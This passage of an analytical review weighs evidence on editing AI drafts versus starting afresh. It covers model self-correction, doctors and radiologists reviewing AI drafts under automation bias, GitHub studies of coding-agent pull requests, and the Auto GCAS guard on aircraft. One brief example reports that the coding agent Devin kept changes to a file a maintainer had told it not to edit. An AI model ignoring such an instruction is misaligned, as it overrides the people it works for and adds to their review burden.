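Averaged over all questions, showing the drafts gives an accuracy of 54.6%, slightly worse than the 55% from scratch. The formula, applied to the averages, wrongly predicts a slight improvement, because 55% of the drafts are right and the break-even point is 54%. More importantly, showing the drafts raises accuracy by 5 points on easy questions and lowers it by 6 on hard ones, which the average does not show. A designer should estimate all four quantities separately for easy and hard questions, and may do best by showing drafts only for the easy ones.

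### From wrong drafts to trusted ones

Most of these experiments used drafts that the researchers knew to be wrong. A trusted draft is usually right, which favors correction over starting again. But it also makes a third option attractive, which is to leave the draft alone. That succeeds with probability $p$, so correction beats it only if

$$p < \frac{w}{1-r+w}.$$

With GPT-OSS-20B's figures for AIME 2024, this means $p$ must be below 39%. Correction beats a fresh attempt only when $p$ is above 62%, so correcting a draft is never the best of the three options for this model on these problems.

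A model that edits drafts has to be more careful when the drafts are more trustworthy. Suppose 99% of drafts are right and the model can repair half of the wrong ones. Reviewing every draft then fixes 0.5% of them. If the model also spoils more than about one in 200 of the right drafts, more drafts end up wrong than if it had left them all alone.

People often ask for a correction because something has already gone wrong. A bug report means the draft probably contains an error, but most of the program may still be right. Such cases are more like the planted bugs in the code experiments than a failed solution to a competition problem. The penalty that Cheng and colleagues found therefore probably overstates the risk when a draft is mostly sound and has a local fault. It is more relevant when the draft's basic approach is wrong.

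Trust might also make the drag stronger. Cheng and colleagues presented each draft either neutrally or as wrong. A model that treats a draft's source as reliable may examine the draft less critically, as people often do, which would make $w$ lower than in their tests.

A designer can reduce this risk by having the model solve the problem before it sees the draft, then compare its answer with the draft's. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong and someone should look more closely. This works well when the answer is a number or a yes-or-no decision. Two correct versions of a long program can differ on nearly every line, so for code the model has to compare what the programs do when they run.

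## Experiments with people who edit or check AI drafts

A wrong draft can mislead people too. When an AI system drafts a report and a professional corrects it, the professional is the trusted corrector and does the job of a safety filter. But nobody can verify a person the way engineers verify a filter.

People who start afresh also make mistakes, so a fair comparison counts the errors in the finished work. Suppose a share $d$ of drafts contain a serious error, reviewers miss a share $m$ of those errors, and a share $f$ of the answers people write from scratch contain a serious error. If editing adds no new errors, it is safer than writing from scratch when

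$$d \times m < f.$$

In *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Patient Messaging Systems*, researchers at Mass General Brigham judged 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients unsafe to send unedited. If doctors missed half of these, 3.5% of the replies sent would be unsafe. Writing from scratch would be safer only if fewer than 3.5% of the replies doctors wrote themselves were unsafe.

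Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked, raises $m$. It can grow even as replies become safer. If a better model cut $d$ to 1%, and doctors trusted it more and so missed 90% of its errors, only 0.9% of replies would be unsafe.

### Nine eye doctors and 144 questions

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, one edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and one told the model what to change. Other doctors then rated the answers without knowing how they had been written.

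| | From scratch | Editing directly | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share of drafts changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The answers that began as AI drafts scored better for accuracy, completeness and safety. This is evidence for using drafts, but only weak evidence about editing, because the doctors left most drafts unchanged and the ratings therefore mainly reflect GPT-4o's writing. Nobody rated the original drafts, so it is unknown whether the edits improved them. The answers written from scratch were only a sentence or two long, and probably left out advice that a longer draft would include.

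Direct editing saved time only on drafts that the doctors left unchanged. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each of these drafts. A draft was roughly 60 words long, so 21 seconds is enough to read it once and think briefly, but not to look anything up.

The doctors did catch some mistakes. One draft told patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and both doctors who worked from it removed the claim. Another draft advised fasting for six hours, which is appropriate for general anesthesia, but these patients need to fast for only two. But of the 142 changes that Sharma and colleagues classified, only 27 corrected wrong or ambiguous statements, while 63 deleted unnecessary text.

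In group discussions afterward, doctors said they often kept advice from the drafts that they themselves would not have given. A doctor who normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair left a draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another said the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". These are recollections, and the researchers planted no errors in the drafts, so the study can't show how many errors the doctors missed.

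Doctors found it least demanding to instruct the model and most demanding to write from scratch, partly because they worried about forgetting something. When doctors who were editing directly disagreed with a whole draft, they usually deleted it and started again. An editor can always start over, but must first notice that the draft is bad enough to discard.

### Planted errors in reports and scans

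In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), a radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans, sometimes from a draft and sometimes from a standard template. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors, such as an invented or missing finding. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in reports that began from a draft and 0.38 in those that began from a template, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds.

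Acosta and colleagues don't say how many planted errors survived, but the 30 reports that began as drafts contained about eight significant errors in total. If 15 of those drafts were flawed, with two errors each on average, then at most about eight of the 30 planted errors survived in a form that the independent radiologist considered significant. The readers had the scan to check against, which is about the best source a reviewer could have.

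However, the AI drafts were compared with a template describing a normal scan, not with a blank page. The template was also a draft, and its typical error was an omission, since a reader who overlooked a tumor would leave the words "no mass" in place. The AI drafts also drew on better information than most, because GPT-4 had assembled them from the findings in the original radiologists' reports.

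People are more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when they have learned to trust its source. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

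Those drops in accuracy overstate the harm, because they combine the loss of a helpful hint with the effect of a misleading one. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced readers would be right about 62% of the time overall. The suggestions made them worse only if they would have been right more often than that unaided, and these figures don't include their unaided accuracy.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a normal variation as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 either way. Experience seems to protect people from the AI's errors, though the groups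 were tiny and judging a mark on an image is simpler than judging a full page of text.

AI drafts can still help on average. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists wrote separate reports on each patient, one by editing an AI draft and one independently. The edited reports scored 4.36 for quality and the independent ones 4.12. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviews another study, in which AI drafts cut the time to read a chest X-ray from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised detection of one kind of abnormality from 84.3% to 90.8%. That study's corresponding author had an employment relationship with the developer.

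These averages are compatible with the results on planted errors. If most drafts are right, drafts can raise the average quality of the reports even if the wrong ones lead readers to make mistakes. A hospital that measured only average quality would not detect that wrong drafts were causing mistakes.

### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers need to know the right answers before they can count the errors that get through. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) show how much this can matter in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI model. The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, as measured against the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays.

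A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same X-rays without seeing those labels. They judged 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. Since 21 of the 27 showed arthritis, a student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%.

The model had learned from labels in the same public collection. If those labels fail to record arthritis in some kinds of knee, the model will probably miss it too, and students will be marked correct for following the model and wrong for rightly disagreeing with it. The experts' grades are also an imperfect answer key, because before they discussed the images, the three agreed on the exact grade only a little more often than chance would predict. Even the direction of the students' remaining over-reliance depended on how the uncertain images were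 treated. Planted errors avoid much of this difficulty, which is a good reason to prefer them.

### Ghostwriter or critic

Experts may do better to write first and ask for criticism afterward. In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) had experts and non-experts write advertisements without AI, with a language model that produced the draft (a "ghostwriter"), or with one that commented on what they had written (a "sounding board"). Chen and Chan then placed the ads on social media and counted the clicks.

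Experts who used the ghostwriter did worse than experts who had no AI. Chen and Chan analyzed the texts and attribute this to anchoring. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), which discusses the experiment, adds that the model's drafts steered experts toward generic ideas. The sounding board helped non-experts write better ads that were closer in content to the experts' ads. It also closed the performance gap between the two groups.

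The simplest explanation for why drafts hurt these experts but help junior radiologists is that people who start from a draft produce work closer to its quality. That helps people who would have written something worse than the draft and hurts those who would have written something better. Originality also matters more in an advertisement than in an X-ray report. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the experts' disadvantage may have shrunk. Clicks also measure how well an ad attracts people, not how accurate it is.

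When the AI acts as a critic, the person writes the trusted draft and the AI proposes changes to it, so the person's approach is kept even if it is mistaken. A model that reads a flawed draft before commenting on it may also adopt the flaw, as the models in the previous section often did.

### Checking everything takes as long as writing

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that drafts reports for patients with conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A small language model summarizes the patient's medication, device readings and conversations, and a physician edits the result. Three physicians reviewed 24 cases and estimated that they changed 8.3% of the content on average. They raised one minor concern and found nothing that threatened a patient's safety.

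The physicians didn't think the drafts had saved them time. On a scale where 5 meant the same as writing the report by hand, they rated the time and effort saved at 4.79, a difference from 5 that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues explain that the physicians remained responsible for every statement, so they checked them all, however good the drafts were. The study relied on ratings and didn't time the work, so a modest saving could have gone unnoticed.

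The physicians had good reason to be thorough. Even after 24 reports without a serious problem, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as nearly 12%, by the calculation in the first section. A reviewer would need a much longer run of reports without serious problems before it made sense to skip parts of a draft.

The eye doctors saved time by approving most drafts after about 21 seconds, while these physicians checked everything and saved no time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports inconsistent time savings in routine use. A draft can save time without weakening the check only if checking is quicker than writing. Checking may be quicker in radiology, because the reader has to study the scan either way and the draft removes some of the typing.

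### What makes a change checkable

Marking the changes in a text shows the reviewer where to look, as a mask does on a picture. If a doctor has approved a 40-sentence letter about a patient and an AI then updates two sentences, software can mark those two. An AI's first draft has no approved version to compare it with, so the doctor has to check all of it.

Marking helps most with omissions. If the system drops an allergy warning from the approved letter, the warning appears crossed out, but if it writes a new letter without the warning, nothing on the page shows the omission. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, gives the same reason why omissions are hard to find. It also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so people can be very good at correcting some kinds of draft. A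 misheard word often looks odd in its sentence, which probably helps.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how many omissions doctors find when they are looking for them. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, carried out 75 reviews of AI summaries of medical conversations and hospital records. Their task was to compare each summary with the full source, highlight anything important it had left out, and edit it. Without further help, they found 50.4% of the omissions. Their individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%.

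In about half of the reviews, software flagged source sentences that the summary had probably missed and summary sentences that the source might not support. In those reviews, the clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of the omissions, more than in reviews without flags, though the difference could be due to chance. Together, the clinicians and the flags covered 79.0% of the omissions, and the reviews took no longer than those without flags.

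That 79% counts every omission that the software flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. According to an automated check of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. The clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of unsupported sentences when they had flags and 47% when they didn't, but they were no more likely to change a flagged one than an unflagged one. So the flags showed the clinicians more errors but didn't clearly lead them to fix more.

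The figures also depend on what counts as important. GPT-5 made the list of omissions, which included only about 15% of the passages that the unaided clinicians highlighted. The software can also flag too much. When Bedi and colleagues set it to miss few omissions, it flagged 62–72% of the source sentences for the three longest kinds of document, so the reviewer still has to read most of the source.

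*What's the Difference?* (2025) tested another way of pointing out differences, which was to show people word patterns that distinguish one group of texts from another. Fifty online workers compared two groups of ten AI-written texts and looked for a systematic difference, such as which crops the texts about farming mentioned. Only 25% found the difference in crops unaided, and 54% reported other differences that were just random variation. More succeeded when they also saw the word patterns. If people miss differences between texts of at most 30 words, they will probably miss small changes in a rewritten contract unless something marks them.

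The eye doctors who instructed GPT-4o saw its revisions marked, with additions in green and deletions crossed out in red. Sharma and colleagues found five cases in which the model carried out an instruction wrongly. In one, it removed the second sentence when asked to remove the third. Sharma and colleagues credit the markings, along with buttons for restoring earlier versions, with helping doctors catch such errors quickly. That is plausible, but no doctor worked without the markings, so the study can't show how much they helped.

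Neither these experiments nor the developers' ratings of patches in the section on code compare reviewers who see only the changes with reviewers who see the whole document. Someone reading the whole document could easily overlook a changed digit, while someone reading only the changes wouldn't see passages that should have changed and didn't. One of the eye doctors noticed that after he corrected a point in one sentence of a draft, the next sentence often repeated the original version. A list of his changes would have shown the correction but not the sentence that contradicted it.

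Marking a change clearly draws a reviewer's attention to it but doesn't show whether it is right. If a dose goes from 5 mg to 50 mg, the reviewer needs the prescription or knowledge of the drug to judge the change. Zhang and colleagues placed charts of each patient's readings beside the sentences that described them. The physicians rated the ease of finding information at 5.08, almost the same as in their usual practice, so having the source close by did not noticeably speed up the check. Knowledge of the subject may matter more. The eye doctors could reject the claim about needles immediately because they perform the operation. A reviewer who had never seen the operation would have found nothing in the draft to suggest that the claim was wrong.

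## Records from systems in use

An experimenter can plant an error in a draft and count how many reviewers miss it, but the reviewers usually know they are in a study. Ordinary work also leaves records of what people do with AI output, and some of these cover thousands of decisions. Many come from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and share code. A developer proposes a change to a project there by submitting a pull request, which contains the code changes and a description. The project's maintainers can merge it into the code, ask for revisions or close it.

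### What maintainers accept

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, collected 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 projects. They compared these with 567 pull requests that the same developers made in the same projects without it. Maintainers may treat a regular colleague's work more kindly than a stranger's, and this matching removes that difference.

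| | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Merged without revision, among those accepted | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median lines added at first | 48 | 24 |
| Several purposes in one request, in a sample of those accepted | 39.9% | 12.2% |

The difference in acceptance is statistically significant, but the differences in revision and in time to merge are not. Some of the extra lines may be tests rather than over-editing, since 18.8% of the agent's requests in the same sample added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the others.

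Watanabe and colleagues also read the discussion of the 92 agent requests that maintainers rejected. Maintainers cited size in rejecting three, and closed one of those in favor of smaller requests that would be easier to review. Eleven were superseded by another solution, five existed only to trigger automated checks, and one introduced a bug. Nobody gave a reason for 59 of the 92, so size could have mattered in many more than three cases.

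Acceptance doesn't measure correctness, partly because maintainers also reject correct patches. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Peralta and colleagues read 717 agent requests and found that only 35.7% of the rejections happened because the agent had failed at its task.

Acceptance also applies to the final version of a request, which may differ from what the agent first submitted. Of the 475 Claude Code requests that maintainers accepted, 214 changed after submission. The changes included bug fixes in 102 requests, about a fifth of all those accepted. Claude co-wrote changes to 88 of the 214. Watanabe and colleagues didn't classify the revisions to the human requests, so it is unclear whether the agent's requests needed more bug fixes.

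A pull request merged without revision may be correct, or nobody may have looked at it closely. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 pull requests from AI agents and found that 28.3% were merged within a minute of submission. These requests changed a median of 68 lines, more than anyone could check carefully in that time. By the study's counts, about 98% of them came from OpenAI's Codex. Developers normally open Codex requests under their own names, so some had probably read the code before submitting it, but the timestamps don't show which ones.

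### Patch size and the work of reviewing

Dao and colleagues wanted to warn maintainers about demanding requests before review begins. They counted a request as high-effort if it was in the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. They trained a model to recognize such requests from facts available at submission, such as the number of changed lines and the types of files, and tested it on later requests. Given a random high-effort request and a random other request, the model ranks the high-effort one higher about 96% of the time. Ranking by patch size alone is right 93% of the time. A maintainer who looked only at the fifth of requests that the model ranked highest would find 69% of the high-effort ones.

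On projects outside the training data, the model's figure fell to 83% and the figure for patch size alone fell to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A small patch is therefore only weak evidence of an easy review in an unfamiliar project. Dao and colleagues found that the cases their model missed included small patches that seemed safe but stalled once a reviewer gave feedback that required judgment.

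Patch size could predict review effort without causing any of it, because hard tasks tend to need large patches and also tend to provoke discussion. Making a patch smaller therefore might not make it easier to review. To separate the effect of size from the effect of difficulty, researchers would have to know how much of each patch was necessary, as they do in experiments with planted bugs.

The number of comments is also a poor measure of how carefully people reviewed a patch. A patch with a flaw that nobody notices counts as low-effort. Dao and colleagues recommend flagging requests that add more than 500 lines and quickly rejecting complex ones without a plan. They acknowledge that a size rule could penalize large changes that a project needs.

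### Bugs that appear after merging

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for errors discovered after code was merged. They drew 2,275 merged requests by five coding agents and 2,275 by humans from popular Python projects, with equal numbers from each project and period. They then searched later changes for descriptions with words such as "fix" or "crash", and used a standard tool to trace the repaired lines back to the request that introduced them.

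In each of the four periods, a slightly smaller share of the agents' requests than of the human ones led to bugs. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and even then it was tiny. The agents' requests were about as large as the human ones and drew more comments, 2.24 on average compared with 1.54.

In an earlier test by other researchers, only 39% of the changes that the tracing tool flagged had introduced a bug, and the tool missed a third of the changes that did introduce one. False alarms obscure any difference between the groups. If false alarms were equally common in both groups, agents could introduce 50% more real bugs and the tool would flag only about 20% more of their requests. The study is therefore better evidence against a very large difference than against a moderate one.

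Bugs can also disappear before anyone reports them. Popescu and colleagues, cited by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, studied about 110,000 requests and found that code from agents was less likely to survive in a project than code from people. When a developer replaces code early, any bug in it may go too, and the tool has nothing to trace.

An accepted patch can still cause trouble for a maintainer. In one request in the study, Devin, an agent made by Cognition, changed a file that the maintainer wanted left alone. The maintainer wrote, "Don't edit this file at all", but the next version still contained some of the changes, and the maintainer had to ask again. The request was then accepted, so it counts as a success in the acceptance statistics.

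### What a patch leaves out

A patch shows the reviewer what would change, but judging it may require knowledge of code elsewhere in the project. In one case, an agent wrote code to find an item's parent, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the patch didn't change.

Farrag's *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (October 2026) measured how common such comments are, using 92,042 comments that people wrote on specific lines of agent requests in 2,034 projects. A program picked out the names of files and functions in each comment and looked them up in the project as it was before the change. In 6.5% of the comments, at least one name belonged to existing code outside the patch. When the program looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, it found matches for only 1.1% to 1.4% of the comments, so coincidence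 explains little of the result. The program misses about four in ten of the real references, which would put the true share nearer 9%.

Reviewers make these comments more often in larger projects. For every tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds rise by a factor of 1.35, which would raise a 5% share to about 6.6%. Most of the rise seems to occur between small and medium-sized projects, and the estimates for large ones are too imprecise to show whether it continues. The rise is similar for human requests in the same projects. Farrag found a slightly steeper rise for agents in some analyses but not others, and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish a real difference.

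The simplest explanation is that a larger project has more existing code for reviewers to point to. In that case, the difficulty comes from reviewing changes to large projects, whoever writes them. Farrag had expected owners and regular collaborators to make such comments more often than other reviewers, because they know the code better, but they didn't.

These comments are a reason to doubt that a reviewer can safely look at only the changed lines. They can't show how often reviewers missed that a patch duplicated existing code, because nobody comments on what they miss. Farrag also studied only requests with at least one comment on a line of code. According to an earlier study that Farrag cites, the typical request receives none.

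### Which AI drafts clinicians use

Medical records systems also keep both the AI's draft and the person's decision. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied 1,570 patient messages to Stanford Health Care for which a language model had drafted a reply. Clinicians used 132 of the drafts and discarded the other 1,438.

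By contrast, the eye doctors in the experiment left about three-quarters of GPT-4o's drafts unchanged when editing directly. The tasks also differed, since the eye doctors answered general questions about one operation, while a reply to a patient often depends on that person's history and on how the clinic works. Still, a draft can't mislead a clinician who ignores it, so the experiments on automation bias may apply to only a small share of the drafts such a system produces.

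The drafts that clinicians used had fewer errors per draft than those they discarded. Chen and colleagues counted 36 errors in the 132 used drafts (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the 1,438 discarded ones (0.69 per draft). Obvious faults were less common in the used drafts. For example, incomplete answers were less frequent by 8.0 percentage points, and greetings with the wrong patient's name by 2.3 points.

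The drafts that clinicians used more often failed to say that the patient needed more urgent care (by 1.1 percentage points) or to explain when to seek further help (by 0.4 points). This is consistent with clinicians rejecting drafts with obvious faults and overlooking subtle omissions. But one draft in 132 is 0.8 percentage points, so each increase could come from only one or two drafts.

All these figures count errors in the drafts, not in the messages that patients received. If a draft lacked advice on when to seek help, a clinician using it could have added that advice before sending. Chen and colleagues didn't score the final messages or the replies that clinicians wrote after discarding a draft. The study therefore can't show how many errors clinicians missed, or whether the drafts made the messages safer.

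A language model also counted the errors, with up to five similar past exchanges for reference. A physician separately checked 100 of the messages, and the two lists of errors matched exactly for half of them. The model found errors in 36 drafts and the physician in 57, but the model listed more errors in total. The rates of 0.27 and 0.69 are therefore rough and could be too high or too low. The comparison between them is more reliable, provided that the model made similar mistakes on both groups of drafts.

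### Guards on aircraft and cars

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot described in the first section. It compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, if a crash is imminent, the system leaves the pilot's flying alone until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. In that rescue, the pilot woke during the maneuver and pulled up harder.

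According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months. One of them was diving steeply to fire at a ground target. In 2021, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Undated accounts give slightly higher totals, with 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* and 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in Lockheed Martin's account.

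AFRL is an official source, but it developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, so all these totals come from the developers. The saves are good evidence that the system prevented crashes, because an aircraft seconds from the ground with an unconscious pilot will almost certainly crash without it. But the accounts list only successes. Judging the system's reliability also requires knowing how often it failed to prevent a crash and how often it took over unnecessarily.

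AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths that occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The saves alone can't confirm that figure. Even if the system had succeeded in 12 out of 12 emergencies, its true failure rate could be as high as 22%, by the calculation in the first section. It would take about 150 emergencies without a failure to show a 98% success rate this way.

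The benefit could still be very large with a lower success rate, because crashes of this kind account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). The F-35 has also had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will start fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

Auto GCAS protects only against collisions with the ground. Collisions between aircraft cause about 24% of F-16 losses, and preventing them requires each aircraft to have data on the others' positions. AFRL had tested a system for this by 2017, but in 2021 it still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft. This is the problem of unseen hazards described in the section on control systems.

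The record also comes from aircraft with human pilots, who try to avoid the ground and rarely need the guard. A learned controller might constantly fly close to the limit, especially if it had trained with the guard on and so never crashed. A guard that fails once in 50 emergencies is very valuable if emergencies are rare, but much less so if they happen every day.

In some cars, a rule-based planner runs beside a learned one, checks its plans and can replace them. Choosing a safe correction is harder here than in Auto GCAS, because pedestrians change direction and a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. Auto GCAS only has to avoid the ground, which doesn't move, and pulling up is almost always right when a crash is imminent. A count of avoided crashes would therefore be of little use on its own for judging a car with this system. An evaluation would also need the distance driven,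 the number of times the rule-based planner took over, and the number of those interventions that were unnecessary or caused a crash.

### What selection hides

Field records can reveal behavior that an experiment would likely miss, such as clinicians discarding more than nine in ten drafts or developers merging patches within a minute. Records also cover rare emergencies that nobody could ethically stage, such as a pilot losing consciousness in a dive.

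The main weakness of these records is that people have already chosen which cases to include. A developer who dislikes an agent's patch can delete it without submitting it, leaving no trace on GitHub. Maintainers select again when they decide what to merge, and this can hide a large difference in quality. Suppose that agents and people each submit 1,000 pull requests, and that 150 of the agents' and 100 of the people's contain bugs. Reviewers reject 100 of the agents' faulty requests and 50 of the people's, and accept everything else. Bugs then remain in 5.6% of the agents' merged requests and 5.3% of the people's. A study of merged requests would find almost no difference, although the agents submitted 50% more faulty requests than the people did and reviewers rejected twice as many of the agents' faulty requests.

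The matched comparison by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues has this limitation because it includes only merged requests. Its result is still useful to a maintainer who wants to know whether the present combination of agents and reviewers lets more bugs through, but much less useful to one who is considering reviewing agents' work less carefully.

The GitHub studies are also not fully independent, because Dao, Mazloomzadeh, Farrag and their colleagues all started from the same public dataset of agent requests, AIDev, and kept only projects that at least about 100 users had marked as favorites. The studies don't cover code inside companies, where the reviewers and the pressures on them may be quite different. None of the four studies compares a small patch with a complete rewrite for the same task, so they are evidence about how people review AI work but only indirect evidence about which design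 is better.

A project could remove much of the selection bias by choosing some requests at random for a second, thorough review, including ones it had merged within a minute or rejected without comment. A hospital could do the same with the messages its clinicians send, whether or not they began as AI drafts. Comparing the two groups of messages would still be difficult, because clinicians may use drafts mainly for the easier questions. The hospital would have to decide at random which questions get a draft to avoid that problem.
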